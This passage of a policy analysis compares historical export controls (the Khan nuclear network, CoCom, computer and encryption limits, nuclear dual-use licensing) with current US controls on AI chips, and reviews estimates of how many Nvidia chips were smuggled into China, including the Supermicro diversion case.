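In a later essay, *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Montgomery goes further and argues that Khan's help slowed his customers down. The plans Khan took were incomplete and described a machine that Urenco had already abandoned. Pakistan dropped work on a simpler design to follow them and needed six years to finish its centrifuge. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, estimates that countries that developed simple centrifuges on their own took two years on average. Iran began running a ten-machine test group at its Natanz plant in August 2003, about sixteen years after its first purchase from Khan.

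The comparison of six years with two is weaker than it looks because Pakistan's machine was complicated and the others were simple. Pakistan also had far fewer engineers and factories than some of the countries that succeeded alone, such as Italy and Sweden, so it might have needed more than two years even for a simple machine.

Albright and Hinderstein draw nearly the opposite conclusion about Iran. They think it would probably have had no significant centrifuge programme without the network. Both views could be partly right. Iran skipped years of early research but was then stuck with a poor machine, because the network had sold it Pakistan's cast-offs.

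North Korea did better, choosing the more advanced Pakistani centrifuge and probably making the parts at home by 2009. But its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium from its own reactor, so Khan's help enlarged its arsenal but did not speed up its first bomb. Khan offered his buyers much the same goods, but the effects varied greatly from buyer to buyer.

### Can states manage without suppliers?

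If home-built programmes were quicker than those relying on smuggled goods, shutting down a smuggling network might do little good and could even push a capable buyer to build its own. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues more generally that nearly all states can now make a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled goods. The machine once required the best workshops in the world, but its design has not changed since the 1960s, while ordinary industry has improved nearly everywhere. Kemp adds that a secret plant is hard to detect.

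The United States was blocking centrifuge sales as early as 1954, when it stopped a company in occupied Germany from selling to Brazil (National Security Archive, 2015). By 1960 Union Carbide, a government contractor, had concluded that even a relatively underdeveloped country could build a small secret plant, though it would need help from more experienced countries to do so quickly, according to a report that the National Security Archive later published.

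Kemp's evidence is a history of centrifuge development in twenty countries. MIT News' *3 Questions*, an interview with Kemp, describes 21 programmes, presumably because one country had two. It also describes interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. Accounts of the result differ slightly because they count different things. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, writes that 13 of the 20 countries built enrichment facilities with no outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) gives 14 that acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Kemp concludes that technology stopped being a real barrier during the 1970s and 1980s.

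This count defines success as developing a centrifuge, and most of the countries on the list never built a bomb. That fits Kemp's argument that security fears, alliances and the shame attached to nuclear weapons explain who builds them, and that governments should work on those factors. It also means that the count does not measure how much controls delay a weapon. The sample includes only countries that developed centrifuges, so it omits any government that gave up early because of the difficulty, although the controls would have worked in that case.

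Critics of export controls and those more sympathetic to them disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, largely agrees with Kemp and stresses how much Kemp concedes. Kemp accepts that controls force states to develop centrifuges themselves and spend time solving the resulting problems, make advanced machines harder to build, and still matter for other routes to a bomb. Montgomery, who thinks better of controls, accepts Kemp's figures and asks why there are still so few nuclear states. Montgomery's answer gives much more weight to organisation. Complicated projects fail in badly run states, and the foreign purchases those states rely on reveal what they are doing.

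What remains in dispute is mostly how many states resemble Italy and how many resemble Libya.

### Libya, which bought nearly everything

Libya sought nuclear weapons for thirty years. In 1973 the French government blocked its attempt to buy enrichment equipment from the company Thomson-CSF. In the 1980s a foreign expert, reportedly a former employee of a German firm, began designing centrifuges at a Libyan research centre. When the work ended in 1992, Libya had not been able to produce a working one, according to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview*. Khan then supplied complete centrifuges, parts, training, technical support, a factory and a bomb design.

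By December 2003 Libya had a large stock of components for the advanced centrifuge but could not assemble a single centrifuge from them. One of the two sample centrifuges that Pakistan had sent in 2000 was unfit for use with uranium. Libya claimed it had never checked whether its nuclear weapon drawings were any good.

Albright and Hinderstein blame a lack of time. Parts for the large order had started arriving only a year earlier, and they thought that Libya, with the network's help, could have been producing significant amounts of weapons uranium by the end of the decade. On this view, the seizure of the *BBC China* stopped a programme that was going to work.

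The delivery record suggests that was optimistic. The network had found willing makers for almost every component except the most demanding one. A South African company had tried to make it and failed, and Libya had received none under the large order. As in the earlier hypothetical case, adding more workshops in Malaysia and Turkey could not make up for the missing part.

Trained people were scarcer still. Khan said that the Iranians and Libyans lacked the infrastructure, trained manpower and know-how. Dennis wonders who in Libya could have used the equipment, and whether the country would have become dependent on its supplier. Kemp treats Libya as an exception because its own institutions held it back. Montgomery also questions Libya's motive, suggesting that it may have wanted the programme partly as something to bargain away.

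Libya is evidence against the idea that a rich buyer with enough suppliers will get what it wants. It also supports Montgomery on tacit knowledge, though not conclusively, because interception, incompetence and half-heartedness would all have led to the same outcome. It is weak evidence about buyers with good engineers, since Pakistan had enough of them and got its bomb using suppliers as scattered as Libya's.

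### What carries over to AI

China is far better able to use smuggled chips than Libya was to use smuggled nuclear equipment. Its AI companies already employ people who can train advanced models, and a server full of chips arrives as a working product. A lack of skills, which did much to hold back Libya's nuclear program, will therefore do little to keep smuggled chips from being useful.

The political lesson of nuclear procurement applies better to AI chips. Washington had the intelligence and the legal powers to act against Pakistan's suppliers, but for most of the 1980s it preferred to keep Pakistan and Turkey as allies. Chip controls also depend on countries that the United States wants as friends for other reasons. In November 2026, BIS extended its chip controls to five countries, including Malaysia, which was a weak point in nuclear export controls in 2003.

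Leakage undermines chip controls less than nuclear controls, because quantity matters more for chips. A country's first nuclear weapon changes its position far more than its tenth does, so a nuclear control that stops 90% of the supply may still fail completely. A chip control that stops the same share still denies the country most of the computing power.

AI's rapid obsolescence also helps the controls, at least in a race. The bomb design that Libya received, by contrast, was of a Chinese warhead tested in 1966, and experts who saw it some 35 years later still thought it very well engineered. Kemp's argument depends on a fixed target, which every country eventually reaches. The AI frontier moves, so a buyer can keep advancing and still remain two years behind. But if the worry is a fixed level of ability, such as a model good enough to help design a particular weapon, Kemp's pessimism applies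 almost unchanged. Better chips and cheaper training will bring that ability within reach of more buyers each year.

Nuclear controls have their clearest advantage over AI controls in inspection, because enriched uranium and plutonium leave traces. IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces at North Korea's Yongbyon site in 1992 and learned from the samples that the country had been separating plutonium it had not declared. In 2003 they found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran. Training a model leaves no comparable physical trace. A large data centre gives off a great deal of heat, which satellites can detect, and heat probably helped analysts find a hidden North Korean enrichment plant. But thousands of lawful data centres look the same from above, and no international agency has the right to enter one and check what it is computing.

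That right comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, which nearly every country has joined. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, but keep a right to civilian nuclear technology. Jenkins counts only nine members known or suspected to have broken the rules in secret, and all but two stopped well short of a weapon, either by choice or because others persuaded them. The supplier states added a list of dual-use goods to their controls after Iraq. After the Khan affair, they agreed on a catch-all rule, and the Security Council required every UN member to have effective export controls.

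The chip controls have no such treaty behind them, and China never promised to do without advanced chips. The controls depend on agreement among a few supplier countries, which Kilcrease (2025), in *Choking on Export Controls?*, called a vital part of any chip strategy. Still, norms should not be overrated, since they did not trouble Slebos, who said he was proud of having prevented wars.

The size of the civilian market may matter most for daily enforcement. Hardly anyone has an innocent reason to order parts for 4,000 centrifuges, so such an order is suspicious in itself. Khan's customers also bought much the same parts as one another, and investigators learned what to look for. But an order for 4,000 AI chips is ordinary business for a cloud company, and the chips in a diverted server are identical to those in a lawful one. A customs officer cannot tell where the servers will end up by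 opening the crate, and has to check who is buying, who is paying, and whether the buyer has a building to house them.

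## What happened to earlier controls on dual-use technology?

Governments have tried before to control goods that ordinary businesses buy in large numbers. During the Cold War and the decade after it, the United States and its allies restricted exports of machine tools, computers and encryption software. They had dropped most of the limits on computers and encryption by the early 2000s. A 1992 licensing system for nuclear dual-use goods is still in force.

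### CoCom and the Soviet bloc

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in Paris in January 1950. By 1987 it had sixteen members, including the United States, Japan and most of NATO. They kept three lists of goods to withhold from communist countries, covering nuclear items, weapons and dual-use industrial products.

CoCom was a weak organisation. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, describes it as a "gentlemen's agreement" that had no treaty behind it and required unanimity for every decision to restrict exports. It had a permanent staff of about a dozen and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year.

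The Soviet Union worked on a large scale to get around Western export controls. In 1981 a KGB officer code-named Farewell gave the West internal records of this effort. According to the records, Soviet agencies met more than 3,500 requests from industry for foreign hardware and documents between 1976 and 1980, about half of all requests. Soviet officials estimated that Western export controls covered about 70% of what they acquired in the West. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, a 1987 review of American intelligence, warns that the officials may have exaggerated their success. But it describes one West German dealer, Richard Mueller, who at one point had more than 75 companies in Western Europe and the United States buying for the Soviet bloc.

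The best-known breach involved milling machines, which cut metal into shape. A machine that moves along more axes at once can cut more complicated curves, and CoCom barred the sale of machines with three or more. In April 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company about half owned by Toshiba Corporation, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four nine-axis machines. Each weighed about 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller nine metres across. Smoother propellers make submarines quieter and therefore harder to track.

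Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler, two-axis model. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computers that steered the machines and told its own ministry that the computers would be used with less advanced equipment. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (King's College London, 2014) recounts that both ministries approved the exports based on these descriptions. Toshiba Machine sold four more machines in 1983, disguised as drilling equipment.

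American intelligence learned of the sales in 1986, according to *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article in the CIA's in-house journal. By then the later machines had been running in Leningrad for more than a year. Japan denied the accusation three times before admitting the sales in mid-1987. The delay also protected the sellers from some charges. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reported that a Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives in 1988, but only over later shipments of parts and software, because a three-year time limit had passed for the machines themselves.

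Estimates of the damage to the US Navy from Toshiba's sales to the Soviet Union ran from $1 billion to $100 billion. According to Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, one $30 billion estimate rested mainly on the assumption that the United States would have to replace its whole fleet of nuclear submarines. The Soviet Union may also have had other suppliers. The Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told* reported that Norwegian police had found that 140 Kongsberg control devices reached the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1984, mostly through companies elsewhere in Europe that attached them to their own machines. Stopping Toshiba would have denied the Soviet navy some very good machines, but the navy might still have made its propellers quieter.

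### Did the embargo slow Soviet technology?

Despite all this buying, the Soviet Union stayed well behind the West. The National Academies panel estimated the gap at five to ten years in most dual-use technology and saw no sign that it was narrowing. Merton cites a 1986 CIA estimate of eight to nine years for semiconductors.

It is unclear how much of the gap CoCom caused. The CIA thought that export controls were only "possibly" a factor in semiconductors and put more of the blame on Soviet management. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) reports that factories chased production quotas at the expense of quality, managers gained little by taking risks on new technology, and design institutes produced computers that the factories could not build without changes. Xerox legally sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, and a 1975 survey found that 85% of design offices still copied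 drawings by hand.

Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, more favourably conclude that CoCom essentially worked. Yet they also describe a truck factory, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all trying to get the same IBM computer. An economy that allocated computers this badly would probably have lagged even without an embargo.

The best argument that CoCom added to the lag concerns manufacturing equipment. The National Academies panel thought that the Soviet Union could learn little from taking apart a few Western chips, because making chips depends more on the factory and its processes than on anything visible in the product. But a few machines for making precision parts could improve everything a factory produced. So an embargo that let finished goods through could still do harm if it held back production equipment. The Soviet record shows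 at least that a buyer can get past controls thousands of times and remain years behind. It is weaker evidence about China, whose companies are much better at using foreign technology.

CoCom closed in 1994, after its members stopped agreeing on which countries to target. Two years later 33 countries, including Russia, set up a looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement.

### Computers and the rising threshold

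The United States required a licence to export computers faster than a set limit, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). It raised this limit between 1992 and 2002.

| Date of change | US licence threshold (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
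| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The figures from 1996 onward are for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia. Military buyers there faced lower limits until August 2000. Some changes took effect a few months after the President announced them.

The limit rose nearly a thousandfold overall, doubling about once a year. Ordinary processors were getting faster, and officials wanted to keep the limit above whatever manufacturers were about to sell in bulk. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor reached between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. Industry expected one of 6,100 that autumn and, early the next year, widely available eight-processor computers rated at 26,000. The government set the limit at 28,000, which the Federal Register (2000) called "a realistic and enforceable control level". *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) puts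 most new desktop computers of 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have needed a licence under the 1996 limit.

Clusters created a separate problem because engineers could link many small computers, none of which needed a licence, to share a calculation. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that such clusters had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit, and called the control of individual machines "ineffective". One research centre in India advertised its own cluster design while on the US Entity List.

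But a cluster was an imperfect substitute. Experts at Los Alamos told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, because staff had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software did on a finished supercomputer. An October 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster did not match a single machine. The State Department, however, maintained that clustering had made effective control impossible.

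The government also relaxed its controls before computers of the newly permitted speed were widely available. It justified the limit of 190,000 MTOPS with an industry forecast that ten companies would be selling machines of about that speed by early 2002. Officials had not checked the forecast independently. GAO contacted all ten companies for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only one was making such machines. Japan, the other leading exporter, had sold none to China, Russia or India in 2001. That year the Commerce Department received only 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15 of them, including six for China.

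The new limit of 190,000 MTOPS also had little to do with military danger. Computers at or below it met 98% of the Defense Department's computing needs. Defense officials told GAO they had based the limit on the market and on what they thought they could control. By then the United States had also fallen behind on inspecting exported computers. More than 700 inspections were outstanding in China, where the Chinese government decided when inspectors could visit. IBM's subsidiary for Eastern Europe and Asia had pleaded guilty in 1998 after a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory received 17 computers illegally.

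In 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with a formula that counted only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) presented this as a way to focus on expensive, custom-built machines. The control remained in place but shrank to cover only the top of the market. AI training relies heavily on shorter numbers, which the 2006 formula ignored. This is partly why BIS needed a new measure, total processing performance, for AI chips.

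### Encryption, which anyone could copy

Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the US government classed most of it as a munition, and American companies could in practice sell foreigners only products with short keys, usually 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about a trillion (2^40) possible values. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, took eight days to find the key protecting a message sent with the Netscape browser. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values, but in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key of that length in under three days.

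Controlling the supply of encryption was close to hopeless, because the methods were in textbooks and programs could be copied for free. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but brought no charges. In 1994 the State Department decided that an American could export a printed book of encryption code but needed a licence to export the same code on a disk. By 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

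The controls also ran into the constitutional right to free speech. In 1992 the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. He sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that program code was speech, and in May 1999 an appeals panel held by two votes to one that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before publishing. The appeals court withdrew that ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government changed its rules before the rehearing, so the appeal produced no binding precedent for anyone who now makes the same argument about AI models.

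Under the new rules of January 2000, companies could sell retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a single technical review, and anyone could post source code online after notifying the government. Some sales to foreign governments still needed a licence. The lawsuit probably helped to free source code, but commercial pressure seems to have mattered more for finished products. Before the appeals court ruled, the government had already moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's more lenient rules in 1996 and relaxed the limit on key length in 1998.

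While they lasted, the controls led companies to put weak encryption into products sold around the world, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using it. Foreign governments that wanted strong encryption could get it elsewhere, so ordinary users bore much of the harm.

### The nuclear list and the catch-all

Iraq's procurement in the 1980s showed how much of a weapons programme a state could build with ordinary industrial goods. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had controlled only items made specially for nuclear use, but in 1992 its members agreed on a second list, of dual-use goods such as precision machine tools and high-strength steel.

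According to *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network* (Blackford, 2005), members generally allow the sale of a listed item unless they see an unacceptable risk that it will end up in a nuclear explosive or in nuclear work outside international inspection. The buyer must state in writing where the item will go and what it is for. When one member refuses a sale, it informs the others to stop the buyer from trying the next country. Each government still makes its own decision, and usually has few ways to check what happens after delivery.

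No list can cover everything a weapons programme might buy, so at the end of 1990 the United States announced a catch-all control aimed at nuclear, chemical, biological and missile programmes. Germany introduced a catch-all in the early 1990s, partly because German firms had helped to build a chemical weapons plant in Libya. The European Union's catch-all took effect in 1995, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted one in 2004.

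Catch-all controls do not affect most trade, but they depend on what the exporter knows. A dealer who has been deceived may not know that a licence is needed. The law can punish exporters who deliberately avoid finding out, but this is hard to prove.

Nuclear licensing has outlasted most controls on computers and encryption, but its survival does not show that it worked well. Blackford argues that it must have worked to some extent, since Iran and Libya could otherwise have bought from established suppliers instead of Khan. That is plausible, though Khan's success in supplying them also shows how far a determined buyer could evade the controls.

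### Why did nuclear licensing last?

The number of suppliers alone does not explain the different outcomes.

| Controlled goods | Suppliers | Civilian market | Ease of copying | Agreement among governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom's industrial goods | Many Western firms | Large | Hard for chips and machine tools | Good until the Cold War ended |
| Computers | Few for whole machines, many for parts | Very large | Fairly easy, by clustering | Weak after 1994 |
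| Encryption | Hundreds | Almost every internet user | Almost free | Weak |
| Nuclear dual-use goods | Many, in dozens of countries | Large, but few suspicious orders | Slow | Fairly strong |

Few companies made complete high-performance computers. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that American firms dominated the market and that their competitors were three Japanese companies, one German and one British, all in countries with similar controls. Nuclear dual-use goods came from far more places. If the number of suppliers determined how long controls last, the computer controls should have lasted longer than the nuclear ones.

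The civilian market probably mattered more. Machine-tool makers lose few sales to nuclear licensing, because few of their customers appear to be building nuclear weapons. Computer companies in the 1990s saw China as one of their most important future markets, and each new product might exceed the limit. A letter from an industry group prompted the 2002 increase in the limit. Higher limits also benefited licensing officials, since the number of computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, after the 1996 change.

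Export controls on encryption failed because anyone could copy a program once it was online, so there was no shipment to stop. Machine tools for a centrifuge factory still have to be shipped. Nuclear technology also changes slowly, so a control list drawn up in 1992 remained useful with occasional revisions, while a limit on computer performance could be out of date within months.

Governments also agreed much more about nuclear weapons than about supercomputers or encryption. Nearly all of them had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but no comparable treaty covered the other two technologies, and after 1994 the former CoCom allies had no common enemy to unite them.

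### Wassenaar and the Russian vote

Wassenaar's members change its lists by consensus, but each government issues its own licences. Members cannot block one another's exports, as CoCom's members could, and one may sell an item that another has just refused to sell.

This makes it easier to loosen controls than to tighten them. When the United States alone raised its computer limit to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002, the group's common limit was still 28,000. The group agreed to the American figure that December, according to BIS's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). By contrast, a government that wants to add an item to the list has to persuade every other member first.

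Russia is one of those members and can still veto changes to their common list, even though many of the others have imposed sweeping export controls on it since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Its opposition has held up most of the important additions they wanted, including new controls on semiconductors and quantum computers. In September 2024 BIS therefore imposed several of these controls outside Wassenaar and waived its licence requirement for countries that adopted equivalent ones. Britain, France, Spain and others had already introduced similar national controls, and in 2025 the European Union added to its own list items that Wassenaar members had failed to agree on.

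Working in smaller groups is quicker, but only the countries that join are bound. China, Malaysia and Singapore have never belonged to Wassenaar either, so even a unanimous Wassenaar decision would leave out some of the countries that matter most to the chip trade. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also works by consensus and includes Russia, but it has suffered less from this because its main lists were in place long before 2022 and need fewer additions.

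### Are AI chips like the computers of the 1990s?

The limit on AI chips may keep rising until the control covers almost nothing, as happened with computers. The main objection to this comparison is that the two controls apply at different points in the supply chain. In 2000 the government controlled finished computers, but the processors inside them were on general sale, and manufacturers expected to make tens of thousands of these processors a month. A buyer who could not get a controlled computer could build a substitute from uncontrolled parts. The AI rules control the chips themselves. Nvidia has most of the market, TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, and TSMC depends on lithography machines from ASML.

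Clustering is also a less attractive way around the AI limit. An H100 is rated at 15,824 TPP and the licence threshold is 4,800, so a buyer would need at least 3.3 chips just under the threshold to match the rated performance of one H100. Replacing 100,000 H100s would take about 330,000 such chips, usually with less memory and slower links.

Military users in the 1990s often needed only a fixed amount of computing. The US Energy Department judged in a 2001 report that 10,000 MTOPS would already be of significant use to China's nuclear weapon designers. Once ordinary computers passed that speed, controlling faster ones did less to hold the designers back. If the AI controls are meant to keep China behind a moving frontier, they can still do so with a rising threshold, as long as the best chips stay well above it.

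The politics are more similar. American chipmakers want access to the Chinese market, as computer companies did, and the government has again relaxed its policy for products that were recently close to the frontier, most clearly for the H200 in January 2026. Consumer hardware is also reaching the limit again. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card released in 2022, has a TPP above the 4,800 limit, and as such cards improve, BIS will have to license more of them or raise the limit.

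Officials also loosened the computer controls partly because they accepted a forecast of foreign supply that turned out to be wrong. The equivalent claim today is that Chinese companies will soon make comparable chips in quantity, so American restrictions only cost American firms sales. Unlike the 1990s clusters, such chips would not need American processors. Officials can check whether that supply exists, as GAO did for computers in 2002 by asking the ten manufacturers what they were making.

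## How many controlled chips reach China by smuggling?

By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably brought the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China, according to the central estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public estimate. Those chips would make up about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's, roughly as much as the American AI company xAI had at the time. Epoch AI's 90% confidence range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggling would have supplied most of China's AI computing power at the top of that range, and would have been a useful addition to legal purchases and domestic production near the bottom.

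The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China in breach of US rules. Chinese companies also rent many chips in other countries, usually legally.

The computing power smuggled into China seems to have grown quickly. Epoch AI's central estimates are 159,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 480,000 for 2025, a threefold rise. The number of smuggled chips rose less, from 169,000 to 280,000. About half of the 2025 chips came from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, and one Blackwell B200 has about two and a half times the computing power of an H100. Smugglers can therefore deliver much more computing power without sending proportionately more shipments.

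### Counting from both ends

Epoch AI made two separate estimates of how many chips are smuggled into China, one based on chips leaving the lawful supply chain and the other on chips received in China.

At the export end, Epoch AI built a database of alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025 from indictments and press investigations, leaving out attempts it knew had failed. The cases add up to about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. Because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may never have reached China, Epoch AI counts between half and all of the servers in the largest case, which involves people linked to the American server maker Supermicro. For Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, it counts anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips that seemed to be missing. It also assumes the reports as a whole are about 80% accurate.

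Epoch AI then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling. This requires a detection rate, the share of all diverted computing power that has been detected.

A simplified version of the calculation shows how much the result depends on that rate. The midpoints of the ranges are about 106,000 H100-equivalents for Supermicro, 55,000 for Megaspeed and 30,000 for all the other cases, for a total of 191,000. Reducing this by a fifth for inaccurate reports leaves 153,000. Dividing that by the detection rate gives the estimated total amount of smuggling.

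| Assumed detection rate | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 10% | 1,530,000 |

The same evidence implies eight times as much smuggling at a 10% detection rate as at 80%. Epoch AI's own estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input. Its median is about 530,000, and its 90% range is 180,000 to 1.6 million, close to the lowest and highest estimates in the table. Uncertainty about detection alone is enough to produce a range that wide.

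There is little evidence on the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%, with a 90% range of 10% to 80% in its main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote. The median draws on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Epoch AI expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because investigators who catch a repeat offender can usually trace earlier deals. That is reasonable, but tax authorities can estimate how much evasion they miss by auditing a random sample of taxpayers, and there is no comparable random check on exported servers.

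Epoch AI estimated the number of sellers in China and how many chips each one sells. Sellers are fairly easy to find because they want customers and Chinese law does not forbid the trade. In the summer of 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 distributors, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips. Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 sellers that year, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. Middle values of 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each would give a total of about 120,000. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and that end users arrange the rest themselves. Including those chips raises the total to about 145,000.

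For 2025, the resale calculation uses a wider range of 20 to 200 sellers and allows for some much larger ones between April and July. During those months, the United States had stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with earlier controls, and the *Financial Times* reported more than $1 billion in sales of smuggled chips. The calculation gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents over both years, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

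Reported sales also show how much the controls raise prices for Chinese buyers. One entry in Epoch AI's case table lists 5,600 H100s worth $140 million at the manufacturer's price, or $25,000 each. A broker calling himself William arranged a Chinese appliance company's order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 each. Epoch AI thinks smuggled servers generally sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price.

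Epoch AI averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion cases because some of those quantities come from indictments. Despite that weighting, the combined median is 660,000, closer to 700,000 than to 530,000, because both distributions have a long upper tail and averaging random draws from them raises the median. Averaging also narrows the range, since a very high draw from one is usually offset by a more ordinary draw from the other.

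Narrowing the range is justified only if the two estimates go wrong for different reasons, but they share some evidence. Supermicro's products were popular with the resellers in the *Financial Times* investigation, and some of those servers may also appear in the indictment. A range of roughly 200,000 to 2 million would be safer.

### Other estimates

Epoch AI modelled its resale calculation on work by CNAS, a Washington think tank. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its evidence included 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable, but a Chinese start-up founder had separately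 guessed in 2024 that China had more than 100,000.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, used the CNAS figure for 2024 and added an estimated 312,000 smuggled H100-equivalents for 2025. Its total for the two years is 452,000, with a 90% range of about 194,000 to 1.3 million. The model's 2025 estimate was 240,000 before prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges in March 2026, so news of that one case raised it by 30%.

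| Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

ChinaTalk's figure for 2024 is higher than CNAS's, although both start from the same number of chips, because ChinaTalk counted every chip as an H100. CNAS assumed that about a third were older A100s, each with less than a third of an H100's computing power. For 2025, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI are closer on the number of chips smuggled (216,000 and 280,000) than on their computing power, because Epoch AI thinks more of them were Blackwells. Epoch AI's figures for the two years do not add up to its total because they are medians, which generally do not add.

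ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggled computing power is about 16% of the total it attributes to China, while Epoch AI's is a third. Most of the difference is because ChinaTalk's total includes about a million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies can use remotely in other countries. Without those, the smuggled share is about 25%.

The agreement between these estimates is weaker support than it looks because the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk took its estimate for one year from CNAS, and Epoch AI used part of CNAS's method. For 2025, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both rely on the same indictment and the same *Financial Times* report.

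Customs records provide a more independent check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the whole gap consisted of AI servers at the prices in the Supermicro case, it would equal about 180,000 H100s, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate. But customs records often differ for reasons other than smuggling. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, so a server assembled in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong might appear only in the Chinese figures.

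Some chips may also leave China after arriving. *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, published in November 2026 by WireScreen, which sells corporate data, identified several Chinese companies offering to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong. At least one said it got the chips from Malaysia.

### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI servers to China. They say the scheme, the largest known, began around October 2023, as BIS was tightening its chip rules. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis of Reuters identify the accused as Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded Supermicro in 1993; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. The servers allegedly went from the United States through Taiwan to Southeast Asia, and then to China.

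So far only Sun has pleaded guilty. His plea, on 8 October 2026, covered four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods out of the United States (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and the court has moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Chang was still a fugitive when the US Department of Justice published *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which said it had cooperated with them.

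It is also unclear how many of the servers reached China. Epoch AI notes that the indictment gives an explicit figure only for April and May 2025, when $510 million worth arrived. Epoch AI counts at least half of the $2.5 billion because the indictment also alleges that most of what the buyer ordered at the defendants' direction went to China.

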